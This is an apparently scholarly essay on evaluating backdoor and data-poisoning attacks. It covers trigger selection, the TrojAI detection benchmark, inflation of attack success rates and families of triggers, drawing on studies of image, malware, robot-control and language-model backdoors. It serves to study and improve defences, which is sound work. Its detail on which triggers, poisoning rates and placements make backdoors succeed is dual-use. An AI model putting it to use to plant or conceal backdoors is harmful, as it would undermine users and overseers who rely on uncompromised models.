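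Under this arrangement, the teams choose almost nothing except how to build the detector and when to submit it. The organisers still make many choices, and in later rounds they did not always make them at random. At first they wrote the text triggers by hand, using phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". The backdoored language models had learned these phrases so thoroughly that, given the first word, they would produce the other two. That made the backdoors easy to find, so the organisers changed the attacker's output from a fixed text to a change in the meaning of the answer, such as an advertisement after a correct reply.

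For models that classify Android apps, the organisers built triggers from the features that mattered most to an unpoisoned model. They wanted a difficult round, so they also tried existing detectors on these triggers. The best detector scored 0.87 overall on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.62 against one type of trigger. An organiser with no favourite team may still have a reason to prefer certain triggers, and scores from a deliberately difficult round are not averages over typical triggers.

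Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to notice. A software bug in the first round left six models without any trigger, although they were labeled as poisoned. Two of them were among the 100 test models. A detector that correctly classified those two as clean would have lost marks, and no team could have discovered why while the models remained hidden. NIST has since published the numbers of the affected models, which is a good argument for releasing hidden tests once they are no longer needed.

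### Victims discarded because the trigger failed

Even a random draw can produce biased results if the organisers discard some of the trained models afterwards. The TrojAI team left 28,235 models out of its main datasets, more than it included. These models either missed the standard for release or were surplus from mass production. Because Reese and colleagues count both groups together, the total does not show how often a trigger failed.

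In at least two rounds, the organisers accepted only models whose triggers worked. For models that answer questions about a text, they required a score above 0.75 on triggered inputs, where 1 would mean that the model always gave the attacker's answer. The rejected models that Reese and colleagues later examined mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none exceeded 0.6. For one group of large language models, every planted trigger had to reach an ASR above 95%. Reese told AFCEA, an association that covers defence technology, that the programme had focused on "reliable triggers", and estimated the ASR of some models at 90 to 95%.

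Such a filter changes the mixture of triggers as well as their average success. Suppose an organiser draws 100 large triggers and 100 small ones, trains a victim model for each, and publishes only the models with an ASR above 95%. If 90 of the large triggers and 30 of the small ones pass, the published collection will contain three large triggers for every small one. Readers will not be able to tell from the collection that 40% of the draws failed.

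Using this collection to judge how well the attack works would be the same mistake as dropping failed runs from an experiment. The filter is easier to defend in a test of detectors. A model that ignores its trigger behaves much like a clean one, so it would be odd to mark a detector down for not flagging it. But the test then covers only strong backdoors, and a weak one may be enough for an attacker who can try many inputs.

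Reese and colleagues checked how much this restriction mattered by running the teams' detectors on rejected models. In the question-answering round the effect was small, with the typical detector losing less than 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. In the language-model round, the top detectors from four teams had scored perfectly on the official test, but their results on the rejected models varied greatly, and the worst did no better than guessing. Only 12 models met the conditions for this second check, so the scores are imprecise, but they show that a perfect official score did not guarantee success on weaker backdoors.

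An organiser can avoid most of this problem by publishing the number of triggers drawn, the number discarded and the properties of both groups.

### A game with a random trigger

Random triggers also appear in theoretical work, where they limit what an attacker can do. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) defines a game in which an attacker modifies a function, such as a trained network. The attacker changes its behaviour on one particular input, called the trigger, and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. A defender then tries to recognise the trigger as inputs arrive. If the defender can succeed with high enough probability, the class of functions is called defendable.

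The attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. An attacker who could pick the trigger might look for a rare input on which tampering is especially hard to notice. When the trigger is random, a strategy that works only on a few such inputs will nearly always fail. According to the paper, this constraint makes defence possible.

In the definition in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, by contrast, the attacker chooses the trigger. If A(τ) is the expected ASR of trigger τ on fresh victims, the two assumptions lead to different summaries of the same attack:

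- when the attacker chooses freely and well: the largest A(τ) among the permitted triggers
- when chance chooses: the average of A(τ) over the distribution of triggers

In the earlier example, where only one of 20 triggers is strong, the first summary is 95% and the second is about 14%. Both are correct, but they describe attackers with different powers.

The theory also shows that a random trigger can help the defender but does not guarantee a successful defence. With unlimited computing power, whether a class is defendable depends essentially on its VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern its functions can fit. With limited computing power, any class that a computer can learn efficiently from random examples can also be defended efficiently. The reverse is not true, and for small decision trees defence is strictly easier than learning. But for the class of all circuits of reasonable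 size, efficient defence is impossible if programs can be scrambled in a strong cryptographic sense to hide how they work.

These results can't be applied directly to an attack benchmark. The trigger in the game is one complete input, not a patch that the attacker can add to thousands of images. The attacker also changes the function directly instead of working through poisoned data. The game still gives a precise reason to draw triggers at random. If someone claims that a method can plant a backdoor with any trigger, it should work with a randomly chosen one. This requirement doesn't apply to someone who claims only that a particular backdoor is dangerous.

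### How people learn to beat a standard

A standard trigger stops researchers from picking the one that best suits their attack, but it stays neutral only as long as nobody adapts to it. Once every paper uses the same white square, researchers will naturally keep the changes that improve their results on white squares. They may end up with a method that works poorly on other triggers, even if they never compare two triggers.

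Hiding the test slows this process but does not stop it. TrojAI teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours, or roughly 60 times a month. The best of 60 equally good submissions with independent errors would score about 2.3 standard deviations above their average by luck alone. Teams could also use each score to adjust the next version, which Reese and colleagues compare to climbing towards the best result by hand. For most rounds, the organisers therefore kept another set of models in reserve to check whether a high score held up on models that had not guided the adjustments.

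They found that detectors easily overfitted to peculiarities of the practice models or of a particular round. Combining several detectors raised scores on the test models, but the gains on the reserve models varied. In later rounds the organisers released fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned, to push teams towards more general methods.

For a benchmark of attacks, the equivalent would be to draw new triggers for each edition and publish the old ones. Scores from different editions would not be directly comparable, because 70% on this year's triggers may be a better result than 75% on last year's. The organiser would therefore have to rerun some older attacks on the new triggers. Language-model benchmarks need the same precaution. If developers tune their methods on the public triggers in BackdoorLLM, a 2025 collection of attacks and defences that Reese and colleagues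 cite, good results there will gradually become weaker evidence about other triggers.

### Whether a random trigger resembles a real attack

The more fundamental objection is that no real attacker would let a stranger choose the trigger. An attacker who needs to fool a traffic camera wants a sticker that works and that nobody will remove. A seven-sided polygon in a random colour may fail on both counts. For text triggers, Reese and colleagues observed that random words are precise but stand out to a reader, while common phrases look innocent but may set off the backdoor by accident. An attacker would weigh these risks according to the situation, but a random draw doesn't take them into account.

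Some triggers may not be available to an attacker. In one TrojAI round, a simulated agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava, and the trigger was a mathematical change to all the numbers describing its surroundings. To use it, an attacker would have to tamper with the signal between the agent's sensors and its network, which Reese and colleagues considered unlikely in practice. In a version they built later, the trigger was a cross-shaped pattern of lava squares. This pattern could occur naturally in the grid, so an attacker would only need to arrange the environment. An ASR averaged over triggers of the first kind may be a poor estimate of what attackers limited to the second kind could achieve.

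Drawing triggers at random also leaves room for human judgement, because someone has to choose the distribution. TrojAI's first and second rounds, for example, drew random polygons from different ranges of sizes. If small polygons are harder to plant, lowering the minimum size will reduce the average ASR of every attack, especially those that need a large trigger. Whoever chooses the distribution can therefore favour one method without choosing the trigger. This is a particular risk when the inventors of an attack also publish the benchmark.

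Supporters of random triggers can accept much of this because their test is meant to compare methods. Even a trigger nobody would use can be informative for that purpose, just as a laboratory test of a car engine doesn't have to follow a real road. The problem arises when authors present the average result across triggers as an estimate of the danger, because the average can hide one very strong trigger.

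An organiser can bring the test closer to a real attack by setting limits on the trigger and letting the attacker choose it within them. For a sticker, the limits could be its maximum size, the colours a printer can produce and the places where someone could attach it. Each attacker searches for a trigger on surrogate models, with the same budget, then submits it with the poisoned data. The organiser trains the victim models and publishes every result. Attackers keep the freedom that a real data poisoner would have, but they cannot see the victim models' scores before choosing a trigger or withhold bad results.

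## How much the choice of trigger changes the result

Choosing the best of several triggers can inflate a success rate only if their measured results differ. If thirty triggers all score 99%, it makes no difference which one the experimenter reports. In practice, the effect of selection depends on how far apart real triggers score and whether the same gaps would appear after the victim models are retrained.

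### Size, position and colour in images

The older evidence comes from image classifiers. In 2023, Abad and colleagues put plain squares on images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They used three sizes (4, 6 or 8% of the image's width and height), five positions and three colours (black, white and a randomly drawn green), giving 45 triggers on the colour images. They tested each trigger on four network designs at four poisoning rates between 0.5 and 2%, and trained every combination five times. They report a total of 11,120 backdoored models, but this appears to include green squares on the grey-scale digits, which they did not test.

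Small changes to the trigger had large effects on the ASR. With ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a poisoning rate of 1%, enlarging a black corner square from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the ASR from 40% to more than 90%. The images had been enlarged to 128 pixels across, so the square grew from about 8 pixels across to 10.

The best position depended on the dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small squares worked about equally well in any corner but mostly failed in the middle, with an ASR of around 10%, about what an unpoisoned model would score under the paper's formula. On Tiny-ImageNet, squares worked in the middle but mostly had an ASR near zero in the corners. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because objects are in the centre of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images but not of Tiny-ImageNet ones.

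The trigger's colour also mattered. A black square in the corner of an MNIST digit does little, since the corner is already black. On CIFAR-10, at the smallest trigger size and lowest poisoning rate, the attack on GoogLeNet had an ASR of about 10% with a black square and almost 90% with a white one. The two squares were in different corners, but the paper reports a similar gap with both in the top right.

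No colour or position was best everywhere, so an experimenter can't look up the strongest trigger and has to try some. Someone who reuses the usual CIFAR-10 corner square on Tiny-ImageNet will see the attack fail and will naturally move the square, which is already a search for a better trigger. The paper's summary table also involves selection, because a trigger gets the top mark if its ASR exceeded 80% on at least one network.

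These gaps may be larger than in ordinary training. Abad and colleagues started from pre-trained networks and kept most of the layers fixed, so a network could learn a trigger only if its existing features responded to it. AlexNet's ASR was nearly 0% in this setup and rose when they let more layers change.

Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, found much smaller differences. All five also worked on the larger study, so this is not an independent replication. They used squares of random pixels in three sizes and four positions, and ran each combination twice. In the ordinary attack, which changes the labels of poisoned images, every square reached 100% once they poisoned 300 of 50,000 images. Position made a visible difference only when they poisoned 25.

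Three hundred images is a poisoning rate of 0.6%. This is close to the lowest rate in the larger study, where changing the colour could still add almost 80 points. The size of the squares probably explains much of the disagreement. On CIFAR-10, the smallest square in the second study was 12.5% of the image's width, well above the larger study's maximum of 8%.

Koffas and colleagues also tested trigger words in film reviews. Putting the words at the end of the review worked best for one network and worst for the other.

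The pattern inside the patch can also matter. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) compared several patterns in 180 training runs across different target classes and network designs. Plain squares and squares of random pixels worked best on photographs of flowers, while sine waves and plain squares worked best on CIFAR-10. The pattern had very little effect on clean accuracy, the other main measurement, so an experimenter could switch patterns without lowering it much.

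### Objects worn on the face

Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested triggers that an attacker could wear. They photographed ten volunteers with seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana and clip-on earrings, and used the photographs to poison three face-recognition networks. Poisoned photographs made up 25% of the training data. Each result is an average over ten training runs, with a different volunteer as the target in each.

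Six of the objects had attack success rates of 94 to 100%, except for white tape on DenseNet, which reached 81%. The earrings were much less effective, with rates of 69% on VGG16, 85% on DenseNet and 58% on ResNet50.

The earrings' weakness is very unlikely to be due to chance. On VGG16, the standard deviation over the ten runs was only 4 points, and the next-weakest objects scored 98%. Wenger and colleagues attribute the weakness to the earrings' position at the edge of the face, because the networks rely on features in its centre.

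Picking the best object would still have inflated the score only slightly, because the coloured dots, which tied for first on VGG16 with 100%, also scored 96% and 98% on the other two networks. Inflation comes from choosing among triggers that are about equally good but give noisy results, so a large gap between the best and worst triggers does not by itself mean that the winner's score is too high.

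### Trigger values in malware

The October 2026 study *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* uses classifiers that judge Windows programs by more than 2,000 measured features. A trigger sets 17 or 19 of these features to particular values. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless training files without changing their labels, so the classifier learns to treat those values as a sign of a harmless program. Malware with the same values may then pass as harmless.

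The experimenters compared eight rules for choosing the values of a fixed set of features. They poisoned 1% of the training files, picked either at random or for their similarity to malware, and ran each combination of rule and selection method three times on each of two datasets. The table gives the mean ASR and standard deviation for five of the rules on the older dataset, EMBER 2018.

| Rule for choosing values | Random files | Files similar to malware |
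|---|---|---|
| MinPopulation (rare values) | 77.71 ± 14.52% | 97.94 ± 0.58% |
| LowSignedSHAP (values that push the classifier towards "harmless") | 74.75 ± 12.59% | 88.74 ± 0.06% |
| CountAbsSHAP (common values with little influence on the classifier) | 69.68 ± 6.34% | 98.87 ± 0.21% |
| Quantile95 (values near the top of the usual range) | 45.55 ± 8.81% | 93.74 ± 1.76% |
| BenignPrototype (values from typical harmless files) | 5.81 ± 1.64% | 42.66 ± 17.93% |

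MinPopulation, a rule for choosing the trigger, scored about 20 points higher when the experimenters changed only which files they poisoned. On the newer dataset, the same change raised its score from 15.74% to 99.14%. A 98% result in one paper and a 78% result in another could therefore come from the same rule.

The spread between runs matters more for deciding which one is best. With random files, MinPopulation leads LowSignedSHAP by 3 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 11 points. Even if the reported averages and spreads were exactly right, repeating the experiment with three new runs of each would put LowSignedSHAP ahead about two times in five. The data clearly show that both beat BenignPrototype, but they don't show which of the two is better.

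Reporting only MinPopulation's best run would have made matters worse. Its three runs averaged 77.71% with a standard deviation of 14.52 points, so the best run must have reached at least 86%, which is at least 8 points above the average. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread well. Assuming a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation starts at about 8 points and extends far beyond the largest standard deviation that percentages can have.

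The top-ranked trigger varied across the four combinations of dataset and file choice. MinPopulation ranked first in two, CountAbsSHAP in one and LowSignedSHAP in one. BenignPrototype ranked last in all four. These experiments provide better evidence for identifying a poor trigger than for finding the best one.

The experimenters tried three versions of the quantile rule and put Quantile95 in the main tables because it gave "the strongest and most consistent results". They disclosed this, but Quantile95's 93.74% is still the best result from three versions, while most of the other rules in the comparison appear to have been tried in only one.

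Which trigger is best can also depend on the criterion. A standard filter for unusual data caught all the poisoned files made with MinPopulation, but only about 6% of those made with Quantile95 when the files resembled malware. An attacker who expects such a filter might prefer Quantile95 despite its slightly lower ASR.

### A reversed ranking in control tasks

Rankings can also reverse between two similar tasks. In *TrojanTO*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) attacked models that control simulated robots. Two of the tasks are to make a cheetah-like figure run (HalfCheetah) and a two-legged figure walk (Walker2d). The model receives 17 numbers describing the body's state and returns six numbers that control its movement. The trigger changes some of the 17 numbers at one moment, and the attack succeeds if all six outputs are close to the attacker's chosen action.

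Dai and colleagues varied which numbers the trigger changed. Changing the first three gave an ASR of 91.5% on HalfCheetah and 88.0% on Walker2d. Changing the first, tenth and fourteenth gave 0% and 1.3%, and changing all 17 gave 0% on both. They used the first three in most later experiments. They also tried to predict which choices would work well from the model's gradients, which measure how strongly its output reacts to each input, but found no relation to the ASR. Without a way to predict a good trigger, an experimenter can only find one by testing several.

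They then changed only the eighth, ninth and tenth numbers and compared five ways of setting the new values. Three failed completely on both tasks. The other two gave these results, each averaged over three training runs:

| Trigger values | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 0.0% | 61.7% |
| Learned by optimisation | 55.7% | 36.7% |

The handmade trigger scored 25 points higher than the learned one on Walker2d but never worked on HalfCheetah, so an experimenter who tested only one of these tasks would have chosen the worse trigger for the other.

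Part of this reversal could be luck. The table doesn't include the spread between runs. If each run learned the backdoor either almost completely or hardly at all, an average of three runs with a true rate of 60% would have a standard error of about 28 points, which is larger than the gap on Walker2d. The gap on HalfCheetah is less likely to be luck, but a trigger that worked in 55.7% of runs would still fail three times in a row about 9% of the time.

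The paper's earlier comparison adds to this doubt. It included the same three numbers with the same type of target action, but the results were 48.0% on HalfCheetah and 56.9% on Walker2d, which match neither row in the table. If that test also used learned values and the same settings, repeating it changed the Walker2d result by 20 points. The settings may have differed, so this is only a hint of how much results could vary between runs.

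### When nearly every trigger succeeds

Wu, Hong and colleagues (October 2026) report a much milder case in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, which studies an attacker who plants poisoned examples in a benchmark or in training data advertised as improving benchmark scores. In one test, the attacker poisons 5% of a multiple-choice benchmark, and the developer trains a language model directly on it.

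In that test, Wu and colleagues trained one model for each of four types of trigger: questions about artificial intelligence, rare words, invisible characters, and answer options labelled "(A)" instead of "A.". ASR ranged from 86.40% for invisible characters to 99.20% for questions about artificial intelligence. Although these results were close to the 100% ceiling, picking the best trigger instead of the worst would still raise the reported ASR by about 13 points.

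In another version, the developer has a language model rewrite the benchmark questions before training on them. The option labels then reached 99.40% and the AI topic 99.60%, so choosing the better of the two would make almost no difference.

The rewriting removed all of the rare words and almost all of the invisible characters. An experimenter can find this large and lasting difference between triggers by reading the rewritten questions, without looking at any model's ASR, so choosing a trigger this way causes no selection inflation.

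A single score close to 100% may come from a lucky run, so it does not prove that a trigger is reliable. The evidence is much stronger when every candidate scores close to 100%, because if runs often failed, some candidates would probably have scored low. Repeated runs that barely differ, like those of BadNets in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, are even better evidence. With results like these, luck may still decide which trigger ranks first, but it can hardly inflate the winner's score.

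However, the experimenter's other choices can create this ceiling. When Wu and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate on the multiple-choice benchmark to 1%, the ASR was 56.20% after training directly on the poisoned questions and above 92% after training on rewritten ones. In a tweet sentiment classification task, some ways of supplying the poison reached an ASR of at least 99% at a 1% poisoning rate, while others stayed below 8% even at a 2% rate. All reached 100% at a 10% rate. These gaps are between training arrangements, not triggers, but they show that a high poisoning rate can hide large differences. Wu and colleagues disclose that they chose the rates for their main experiments after seeing these results.

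An easy target can have the same effect. In the control tasks, Dai and colleagues reached an ASR of at least 99% when the attacker aimed to push every output to one end of its range. For targets inside the range, the ASR was between 11% and 78%. They note that earlier studies commonly used a fixed target at the end of the range, where differences between triggers would be hard to see.

### Where luck has the most room

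The malware study shows when results vary most between runs. Its two main tables report a standard deviation over three runs for each of 32 combinations of rule, dataset and file choice. The next table groups these combinations by mean ASR. No result lies close to either boundary.

| Mean ASR | Combinations | Median standard deviation | Range of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 9 | 0.8 points | 0.1–3.3 |
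| 20–85% | 11 | 12.6 points | 6.3–19.9 |
| Above 85% | 12 | 0.4 points | 0.0–5.8 |

Every combination in the middle group varied more than any combination in the other two groups. Some of this is unavoidable, because an average near 0 or 100% leaves the individual runs little room to differ.

Suppose an experimenter tests eight equally good triggers, each with an ASR that varies by 12.6 points between runs, and picks the one with the highest measured ASR. With one run per trigger, the winner's ASR would be inflated by about 18 points on average. With three runs each, the inflation would be about 10 points. If ASR varied by only 0.4 points between runs, one run per trigger would inflate the result by about half a point.

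Low poisoning rates are risky because they often put an attack close to the point where it starts to work, which was between 10 and 25 poisoned examples in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. Near that point, a slightly better trigger and a slightly luckier run can have the same effect on the result. Researchers have good reason to test attacks there, since an attack that needs few poisoned examples is harder to notice and more impressive to report, but that is also where they most need repeated runs.

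An attack with a low average success rate can still be dangerous. On the shopping agent that Muhamed and colleagues tested, most random pairs of poisoned examples failed, but a few worked well. An experimenter who sees mostly failures may still find one large success, and a single test can't show whether it will happen again.

### The missing crossed experiment

The direct way to measure selection inflation is to train many victims with each of many triggers. The experimenter picks the winner using one set of runs and checks its score in the others. Here is a small invented example with three triggers and three training seeds:

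| Trigger | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| B | 70% | 85% | 70% | 75% |
| C | 65% | 70% | 80% | 72% |

With seed 1, the experimenter would choose trigger A and report 90%, but A averages 67.5% with the other two seeds, a drop of 22.5 points. With seed 2 the experimenter would choose B, which drops by 15 points, and with seed 3, C, which drops by 12.5. The average drop, about 17 points, estimates the selection inflation without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. The three triggers in this example are almost equally good, and each scores highest with one seed.

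No published study seems to have done this calculation for backdoor triggers. The closest is probably the plot of six triggers under several seeds by Zhang and colleagues in *Red Alarm*, but most of its values are so close to 100% that there is little inflation to measure. The seeds also affected only the fine-tuning, after the attacker had planted all six triggers, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of luck on the planting.

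None of the other comparisons isolates the variation between runs. Wu and colleagues trained only one model per trigger, so a good trigger can't be distinguished from a lucky run. Dai and colleagues averaged three runs but didn't report how much the runs varied in their trigger comparisons. Wenger and colleagues did ten runs for each object, but each run had a different target, so the effect of the target is mixed with luck. Still, neither the target nor luck could plausibly explain the earrings' poor results.

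In the malware study, the eight rules' average ASRs with random files on EMBER 2018 have a standard deviation of about 25 points. Variation between runs alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 5 or 6 points. As a rough estimate, using the normal approximation from the worked example, about 95% of the variance between the averages comes from lasting differences between the rules. Selecting the rule with the best average would then inflate its ASR by about 2 points, or about 5 with a single run per rule.

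That is reassuring, but the eight rules were deliberately different, and at least one was very weak. A researcher who tries eight small variations on a promising trigger will choose among candidates that are much closer together, so luck will affect the outcome more. The estimate also relies on only three runs per rule, and the winning rule had the noisiest results.

Abad and colleagues may already have the data for a better answer, since they trained five victim models for each of 45 squares in every colour-image setting. They repeated the runs to reduce the effect of randomness, but anyone with the individual scores could also measure that effect by selecting the best square in one run and checking it in the other four, separately for each poisoning rate.

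A new experiment could take only ten hours on one processor. Twenty triggers with ten seeds each make 200 training runs, and Muhamed and colleagues needed three minutes per run in their smaller language-model settings. The experimenter should repeat the test at several poisoning rates, including one where the attack succeeds about half the time. At 5 or 10% poisoning, the test might show no inflation simply because every trigger works.

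## How to score a family of triggers

In most of the comparisons so far, the experimenter trained a separate victim for each trigger. Some papers make the broader claim that a single victim, backdoored with one trigger, also responds to others, such as fainter copies of a patch or the same patch in a different place. To support this claim, the experimenter has to test a trigger family, which is a set of triggers defined by a rule, with a stated way of sampling its members.

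The claim "this backdoor works with white squares" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify how large or faint the squares may be, where they may go, or how often each kind should appear in the test. It also doesn't specify whether the backdoor must work for every square or only on average. An experimenter who settles these questions after seeing the scores can choose the answers that make the attack look best.

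The limits of the family affect the score because a small change can disable a trigger. According to *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019), if every poisoned training image has a visible pattern in exactly the same place, moving it by a single row or column of pixels at test time severely weakens the attack. The mismatch results of Li and colleagues are consistent with this. An attack this sensitive to position would score high on a family that contains only the original position and low on one that also includes the neighbouring positions.

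### One attack at ten opacities

In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested families of triggers that vary in strength, such as a square patch at different opacities. They trained a model at each opacity and tested it at all the others. Models trained with a faint patch usually responded to stronger ones too, but those trained with a strong patch often did not respond to fainter ones.

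The best training strength therefore depends on the strength used in the test. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reports the same pattern for a tiny corner patch. With the test strength held at 0.5, the ASR rose with the training strength up to a point and then fell. Those results are averages over 25 runs, so they don't depend on a single model.

Image compression or poor lighting may weaken a trigger before it reaches the model, so an attacker can't always control its strength. Lin and colleagues therefore measured the lowest ASR over ten test opacities, from 0.1 to 1.0. They call this the worst case, meaning the worst for the attacker. When they poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, giving half of the poisoned images a faint patch and the other half a stronger one, the worst-case ASR rose from 10.61% to 92.77%.

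The first figure means the attack failed completely at some opacity. Lin and colleagues seem to count test images that already belong to the target class, so a model unaffected by the trigger still scores about 10% with ten classes.

In their abstract, Lin and colleagues attribute the 92.77% improvement to a mixture of opacities 1.0 and 0.1, but their table gives 66.98% for that mixture and 92.77% for a mixture of 0.7 and 0.1. In the guide to their code, they describe the improvement more carefully, as at least 66.98% and above 90% only "in extreme cases".

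Their appendix has the result for every test opacity, so we can calculate what other choices of family would have shown:

| Training opacity | Worst ASR, test opacities 0.1–1.0 | Average ASR, 0.1–1.0 | Worst ASR, 0.2–1.0 | Average ASR, 0.2–1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 only | 10.3% | 59.0% | 10.3% | 64.4% |
| 0.3 only | 11.7% | 90.4% | 92.6% | 99.1% |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 67.0% | 92.8% | 85.3% | 95.7% |
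| 0.7 and 0.1 | 92.8% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

If the family includes opacity 0.1, training on a mixture of opacities 1.0 and 0.1 beats training at 0.3 alone by 55 points on the worst member and 2 on the average. If the faintest test opacity is 0.2, training at 0.3 alone is better by 7 points on the worst member and 3 on the average. A conventional test at full opacity would not show these differences, because all four attacks score at least 99.95% there.

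The mixture of 0.7 and 0.1 is best in every column, so the evidence for mixing doesn't depend entirely on the family, but the size of the advantage does. The mixture beats training at 0.3 alone by 81 points on the worst of ten opacities, but by less than one point on the average of the nine highest.

The sampling rule can change the result just as much. The average of 59.0% for training at full opacity gives all ten test opacities equal weight. If the patch is a printed sticker whose opacity never falls below 0.7, the relevant average is 99.9%.

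Mixing helps much less when the family is defined by size. Lin and colleagues also tested patches from 2 to 10 pixels wide. Training only on patches 3 pixels wide gave a worst ASR of 77.3% across the nine widths. Of the eight mixtures of this width with one other, only one did better, at 80.9%, and the other seven had worst ASRs between 14% and 73%.

Even these comparisons may depend on luck. Lin and colleagues don't report repeated runs for the mixtures, and 92.77% is the best of the seven in their table. They also trained a model on a "mixture" of width 3 with itself, which should be the same as using width 3 alone. Its worst ASR was 16.8%, compared with 77.3% for width 3 alone. If nothing else differed between the two experiments, randomness in training changed the worst score by about 60 points. The general benefit of mixing opacities is better supported, because all seven mixtures did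 far better than any single opacity.

### Triggers from training and triggers first used in the test

Every mixture in the opacity experiment included opacity 0.1 in the training data, but the model trained at 0.3 alone was trained on no patches that faint. The test at opacity 0.1 therefore compares models that were trained on that trigger with one that was not.

A high ASR on the triggers used in training shows that the attacker managed to plant several at once. If ASR is high on new triggers, the backdoor generalises, so a defender who finds and blocks the planted triggers may not have removed the danger.

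Including a trigger in the training data doesn't guarantee that it will work. When Lin and colleagues trained a model with a patch at opacity 0.1 alone, the attack success rate (ASR) at that opacity was 11.6%. The faint patch worked only when they combined it with a stronger one.

The mixture of opacities 1.0 and 0.1 shows why papers should report results for trained and untrained opacities separately. The attack scored lowest, at 67.0%, on opacity 0.1, which was in its training data. It averaged 95.2% on the eight opacities it had not been trained on. Reporting only the lowest score would wrongly suggest that the attack generalises poorly.

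Some new triggers differ more from the training triggers than others. A test opacity of 0.5 is new to this model, but it lies between two opacities used in training. A patch with a different shape would be a harder test. The description of the family should state how its members differ from the training triggers and whether any of them appeared in training.

### Four measures for one backdoor

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, provide a clear set of measures for new triggers. In their attack, the victim's training data contains only one trigger, and every member of the test family is absent from it. Let a(τ) be the measured ASR of trigger τ on the victim, τ₀ the training trigger and Q the rule for sampling members of the family. The measures are:

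- training-trigger ASR = a(τ₀)
- family average = the mean of a(τ) when Q supplies τ
- gap = a(τ₀) − family average, or zero if the family average is higher
- spread = the standard deviation of a(τ) over the members

The gap describes how much of the original effect disappears when the trigger changes. It is one-sided, so an attack gets no extra credit if new triggers work better than the training trigger. The gap is useful only alongside the family average, because a weak attack can also have a small gap. If the training trigger scores 20% and the family also averages 20%, the gap is zero.

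The spread shows whether all members work about equally well or a few good ones raise the average. It describes differences between triggers, so it can't replace repeated training runs. Feng and colleagues report an ASR of 99.5% ± 0.0% for the training trigger in one table. The spread is zero because there is only one trigger, but its ASR would almost certainly vary a little if they retrained the victim.

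The tests covered 75 combinations of dataset, network design and poisoning rate. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the family average was at least 90.0% for every combination of dataset and network design. Across all 75 combinations, the largest gap was 5.4 points and the largest spread was 4.7 points. These are strong results for the families tested.

### Five members with very different scores

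Suppose an attacker plants one trigger, which scores 97% on the victim model. The experimenter then tests five new triggers from the same family, and they score 98, 95, 60, 40 and 12%.

The family average is (98 + 95 + 60 + 40 + 12)/5 = 61%, and the gap is 97 − 61 = 36 points. The members differ from the average by 37, 34, −1, −21 and −49 points. The mean of the squared differences is about 1,074, so the spread is √1,074, or about 33 points.

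An experimenter who reported only the best member of the family would claim 98%, which would look like perfect generalisation because it is one point higher than the training trigger's score. Reporting only the worst member would give 12%. All of these figures come from the same victim and the same five tests.

Whether the average, worst or best score in the family matters depends on what the attacker can do. The average fits an attacker whose trigger varies in a way the sampling rule describes well. The worst score is relevant to a claim that the attack works however the trigger changes. The best score fits an attacker who can try all five triggers on the finished model, and the paper should then confirm the chosen trigger's score on new test inputs.

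The worst score also depends on how many triggers the experimenter tests, because testing another one can lower it but can't raise it. A fair comparison of worst scores therefore requires testing the same number of triggers for each attack. Even then, a single unlucky measurement can decide the result. The score that 90% of triggers exceed is less sensitive to one extreme case.

Five members are too few for a precise average when they differ this much. If the experimenter drew them at random from a large family, the standard error is about 16 points. With 50 members and the same variation, it would be about 5.

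More members can't make up for having only one victim. Unlike the random triggers in the earlier proposal, which each had their own victim, these all depend on the same training run. If that run learned the backdoor unusually well, all the members may score too high. When every victim faces the same members, the standard error of the family average is roughly

√(variance between victims / number of victims + variance between members / number of members)

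Suppose the family average varies between victims by 8 points, the run-specific spread assumed earlier. Testing 50 members on one victim then gives a standard error of about 9.5 points. Testing thousands of members on that victim would reduce it only to 8, while testing 50 members on each of five victims would reduce it to about 6.

### How the choice of members changes the score

The same planted trigger can have a family average close to 100% or close to chance, depending on how the new members of the family are drawn. Feng and colleagues show this on CIFAR-10 by keeping the training trigger fixed and drawing the new members in five ways. In the table, "permitted changes" are changes to the trigger within a limited set of directions.

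| How the members were drawn | Family average | Gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a program trained to stay close to the planted trigger's effect | 97.1% | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Permitted changes at random, screened on a surrogate | 93.5% | 6.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Permitted changes, evenly spaced | 91.4% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Permitted changes at random, no screening | 75.0% | 24.5 points | 9.9 points |
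| Changes outside the permitted directions | 10.1% | 89.4 points | 0.1 points |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a new trigger works if it has nearly the same effect on the network's internal representation as the planted one. The table supports this. It also shows that the backdoor generalises to the first family of triggers but not to the last, so no single success rate can describe how well it generalises to new triggers.

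In the table, evenly spaced members average 16 points higher than random ones, though the two averages should be about the same if both sets cover the same region. With a spread of 9.9 points, chance is an unlikely explanation unless there were very few members. The evenly spaced members may have stayed closer to the planted trigger or gone through some screening, but the paper doesn't show whether either happened.

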